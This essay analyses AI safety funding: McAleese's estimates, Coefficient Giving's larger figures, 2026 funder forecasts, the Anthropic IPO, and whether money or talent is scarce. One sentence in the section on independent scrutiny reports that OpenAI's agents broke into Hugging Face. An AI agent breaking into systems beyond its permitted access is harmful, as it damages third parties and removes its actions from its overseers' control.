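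The new count also casts doubt on the $1 million estimate for universities. Roughly 130 of the technical FTEs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* are in university groups. If sources other than EA funds paid for only 13 of them, at $100,000 each, they would spend $1.3 million. The list includes 20 FTEs at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which Leech named in 2020 as a centre that did relevant work without mentioning advanced AI or alignment.

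McAleese's 2025 estimates are 30 technical FTEs at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 10 at Conjecture, for a total of 95, compared with 60 at the midpoints of his 2023 ranges. At the 2023 costs per employee, this raises estimated spending from $30.5 million to $48 million. He also lists 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who would add another $10 million. These figures are probably still too low because they leave out pay rises since 2023 and may miss staff whom the companies don't list publicly.

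AISI's public budget allows a more direct test of the formula. In 2025, McAleese counted 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs there. Even with a generous average salary of £150,000, his formula gives a yearly cost of £22.5 million, about a third of the £66 million that DSIT budgeted for 2025/26. Either the institute has many more staff than he counted, or it spends far more than twice its wage bill, for example on computing and outside research. If the same is true of the AI companies, his estimate for them could be too low by a similar factor.

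## How later figures compare, and whether money or people are scarce

The reader who built a summary table from McAleese's post projected $189 million of AI safety funding for 2024. McAleese later counted $111.2 million.

| Source of money in 2024 | Reader's projection | McAleese's count |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $80 million | $63.6 million |
| SFF (the reader lists Jaan Tallinn) | $20 million | $13.2 million |
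| FLI | $30 million | $5 million |
| National Science Foundation | $5 million | $10 million |
| LTFF | $2 million | $4 million |
| AI companies | $30 million | not included |
| UK taskforce | $20 million | not included |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | not included | $9.9 million |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI safety fund | not included | $3 million |
| Manifund, a crowdfunding platform | not included | $1.5 million |
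| Other | $2 million | $1 million |
| Total | $189 million | $111.2 million |

The AI companies and the UK taskforce make up $50 million of the $77.8 million gap. McAleese counts $14.4 million from three programmes that the reader left out, which offsets part of that $50 million, so differences in coverage explain a little under half of the gap.

The rest comes from different figures for the same funders, above all FLI. The reader assumed that FLI could turn its cryptocurrency gift into $300 million and would spend it over ten years. McAleese based his $5 million estimate on the grant programmes FLI announced in 2024, and called the estimate uncertain. His figure looks closer to FLI's usual pace, since the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts FLI's 2025 grants at $7.08 million.

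McAleese's figure for SFF may be too low. He gives the fund's 2024 total for all causes as $19.86 million, but SFF's chart shows $41 million. Grants outside that year's main round might account for the difference. If two thirds of the $41 million went to AI safety, the same share as in McAleese's count, SFF gave the field about $27 million.

### Coefficient Giving's higher figure for 2024

A larger discrepancy appeared in September 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and connecting people who work on the problem). That is about 2.6 times McAleese's $63.6 million for the same funder, and using it would raise his 2024 total to about $216 million. Coefficient committed $351 million to this work in 2025 and was on track for more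 than $1 billion in 2026.

Late publication probably explains part of the $104 million difference. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving usually lists a grant within a few months of making it, and sometimes waits until the grantee has announced it. McAleese made his count in January 2025, so he probably missed many grants from late 2024. The amount he missed is unknown, but the 2026 data has large gaps. On 1 November 2026, Coefficient's two relevant funds listed $287 million of grants for the year, less than the $352 million that Coefficient says it committed in August alone. The lists did not include Coefficient's largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

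The same delay may have distorted McAleese's 2023 figures, which he published in January 2024. His 2022 figures come from a version published in July 2023, after Open Philanthropy had at least six months to complete its list. Some of the apparent fall from $73 million to $46 million could therefore be due to how soon after each year he counted.

Other grants never enter the database. Coefficient keeps a few private because publicity could endanger the grantees or make their work less effective. A larger omission is money from outside donors. Open Philanthropy says in *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* that the database generally leaves out grants it recommends to donors other than Good Ventures, and that these donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. 15% of the $168 million would be about $25 million, or a quarter of the gap.

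This calculation rests on two guesses, because Coefficient doesn't specify whether the $168 million includes other donors' money, and the 15% covers all causes, not just AI safety. The share for AI safety could be lower, since one of the main joint efforts that year was a $104 million fund against lead poisoning. The omission has probably grown since then. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025, more than double the previous year's amount.

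The two figures also cover different work. Coefficient's figure includes fieldbuilding, and in 2024 Open Philanthropy ran a capacity-building programme separately from its programme on AI risk. McAleese may have left that programme out, but his comment doesn't list the categories he searched. The amount could be substantial, since in 2025 the fund that seems to have taken over the work listed $85 million, next to $324 million for Coefficient's main AI fund. However, McAleese counts AI policy grants, and Coefficient doesn't mention policy in its description of the $168 million. If Coefficient left those grants out, the real gap is even larger.

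The difference between commitments and payments explains little, because McAleese also counts a multi-year grant in full in the year it was awarded. The distinction matters more for the 2026 figure, because Coefficient's $1 billion includes grants that will fund work over several years, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

The documented reasons for the gap are the publication delay, the private grants, the missing outside donors and the separate programme, but how much each contributes is a guess. Coefficient has now had time to publish its 2024 entries, so a recount would show how much of the gap came from late publication.

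### The main funders in 2026

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* of 1 November 2026 estimates what thirteen funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and will give in 2026. The table shows the largest funders and the fund that replaced LTFF.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | estimate from grants in preparation |
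| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | target on a page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | its upper limit for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million | job advertisement |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | its forecast for one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | private communication |
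| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | $1.2 million | $4 million | money left when LTFF closed |

The thirteen estimates total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals include some money twice, such as the roughly $2 million from LTFF that Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new funder, will distribute. They also cover a broader range of funding than McAleese's count, so dividing $1.85 billion by his $111.2 million would exaggerate the growth. Coefficient's figures, which show roughly a sixfold increase in two years, are a better guide because one organisation reports them for the same kind of work.

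Estimates for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, show how uncertain these figures are. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $350 million for 2026 by doubling the rise in the giving total on Longview's website between December and June, from $89 million to $266 million. The November edition put it at $200 million. McAleese doesn't mention Longview, and his chart leaves out smaller funders. But Longview directed more than twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, which puts its 2024 figure somewhere below $30 million, and that could have been larger than his figure for SFF.

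The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the main newcomer. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. The programme covers the safety of AI models as well as biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people. Some of this work would fall outside McAleese's definition.

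SFF recommended $63.13 million in its main 2026 round, up from the $14 million to $28 million it had expected. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million of this and Dustin Moskovitz $29 million. Both are also backing Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz is Coefficient's main donor, so the longer list of funders doesn't mean the field has many independent sources of money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* points out that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence has not yet brought in much money from new donors.

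LTFF, which McAleese recommended to individuals and small projects, gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. The Transformative AI Fund started with about $0.9 million of LTFF's remaining money. Much of the demand for small grants may now go to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, nearly all of it that year.

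Manifund, which publishes the Bulletin, also launched a grant database called Trace in August 2026. At first it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants, according to *Announcing Trace*. By November it covered $3.5 billion. The $700 million increase may include older grants that Manifund found later, so it doesn't measure new giving.

Trace draws on many more sources than McAleese did, including tax filings and recipients' own disclosures. But Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some amounts are best guesses. Trace lists an estimated total of $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund but links only 9% of it to individual grants. The database is useful for looking up a grantee, but its yearly totals need the same caution as McAleese's.

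### Future giving and AI share prices

Much of the money the field hopes for next depends on the value of AI companies. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) values the charitable commitments in Anthropic stock at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95, and $144 billion two trading days later, when they closed at $87.64. The total includes a company fund with 5% of the shares, shares employees have pledged, and the company's matching contributions.

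It excludes the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their own shares, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Little of this money can be given away yet. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. But according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The co-founders may have to wait up to a year, and the company fund has no timetable for giving.

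The money could also go to causes other than AI safety. Olson reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) that Anthropic plans to keep much of its safety research inside the company and suggests AI's effects on the labour market as one use for the fund. McAleese's definition excludes labour market effects. Still, 1% of $144 billion would be $1.4 billion, about three quarters of what the Bulletin's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026.

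Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, mentions about $40 billion a year in new philanthropy for all causes, assuming that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public and that donors spend 10% of the new wealth each year. When Smith (2026) asked in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* how large Coefficient itself might become, Berger said it had "basically no idea" because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals.

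Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which runs partly on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The argument is stronger for future money than for current grants, since Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune originally came from Facebook. But they invested early in Anthropic and moved that stake to a nonprofit in 2025, as Pollard reports. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is tied more directly to the industry through its 26% stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $130 billion in October. Astralis is an exception because it accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

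A fall in share prices could leave new organisations without funding. One commenter on the EA Forum recalled that people quit their jobs to start AI safety organisations when the FTX Future Fund appeared, then had to compete for much less money when it collapsed. The comparison with FTX is limited because Anthropic is a real business with large revenues. But an organisation that hires staff because donors have pledged shares would face a similar problem if those donors gave less or later than expected.

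Coefficient Giving, by contrast, is responding to the uncertainty by increasing its grants now. Organisations need time to grow, and it wants them to have the staff and plans to use new money if it comes. This makes sense if Coefficient can keep supporting them if other donors don't arrive. Otherwise, faster growth now would make a later shortage worse.

### Whether funding or talent limits the field

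If this money does arrive, its value will depend on whether the field can use it. McAleese asks whether AI safety is short of talent or funding, and suggests comparing how much the field would gain from one more talented person with how much it would gain from that person's salary, for example $100,000. The salary is worth more if money is short and talented people are plentiful, because an organisation can quickly hire someone with it, while the person is worth more if talented people are rare, because the money would otherwise sit unspent.

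The test sets the price too low, because by McAleese's rule of thumb an employee costs about twice their salary. The fair comparison is therefore between a person and $200,000. The answer also depends on how talented the person is, as McAleese acknowledges. Someone who could lead a research group may be worth far more than $200,000 to the field, even if the field has plenty of junior applicants.

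McAleese's main evidence comes from SERI MATS, which trains new researchers under experienced mentors. Its summer 2023 programme accepted about 60 of 460 applicants (13%) and cost less than $1 million, so he concludes that neither talent nor money was the limit. He suspects that mentors and people able to create such a programme were scarce. This is plausible, but the number of applicants doesn't show how many could have done good research, and the organisers may have turned some away because they weren't ready.

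*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* also cites an argument from 80,000 Hours that talent limits the field more than money does, because donors can provide money quickly but training takes years. McAleese replies that a shortage of talent can itself be a shortage of money, since training programmes need funding. A shortage of money can likewise be a shortage of talent, when donors hold back because they see no promising projects. He concludes that money, talent and leadership all limit the field to some extent, and that more of any one would help increase the others. That is probably true, but it doesn't much help a donor choose between funding a training programme, a salary or a new organisation.

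By 2026, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, named its own staff's time as the main limit on its work and saw more promising projects than people to work on them. One of its teams, recruiting that spring, expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. It warned that leaving a post empty usually delayed that funding by another year.

A reader doubted that grantmaking needed to be so slow. SFF's temporary recommenders distribute millions of dollars in a round that takes them a month or two, and the reader named five established organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. The team's leader replied that some organisations want a wider range of donors, that some extra spending would be useful but fall below Coefficient's standard, and that nobody had yet investigated other requests. The leader added that much of the team's time goes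 into identifying missing projects and finding founders for them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

The Bulletin's estimates of staff numbers fit this explanation. Coefficient has the equivalent of about 75 full-time staff working on AI safety and expects to give $1 billion in 2026, or roughly $13 million per person. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million with the equivalent of about one full-time person. The comparison is rough because Coefficient's number includes a share of its support staff, but it suggests that the shortage of grantmakers depends partly on how a funder chooses to work. Coefficient could probably give money away faster if it created fewer organisations itself and did less checking.

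Founders may be harder to find than grantmakers. In September 2026, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It believes that many potential founders now work at AI companies. Suitable founders can get funding quickly. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute he is setting up.

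The Transformative AI Fund's team also considers organisations and founders scarce, but argues that the number of founders depends on money. Starting an organisation often means giving up a secure job for months of uncertain fundraising, so reliable early grants could persuade more people to try. McAleese makes a similar argument about training researchers.

Money still seems scarce for small projects. In 2026, the online grant programme grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for a share of $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and the money went to 33 projects, at an average of about $30,000 each.
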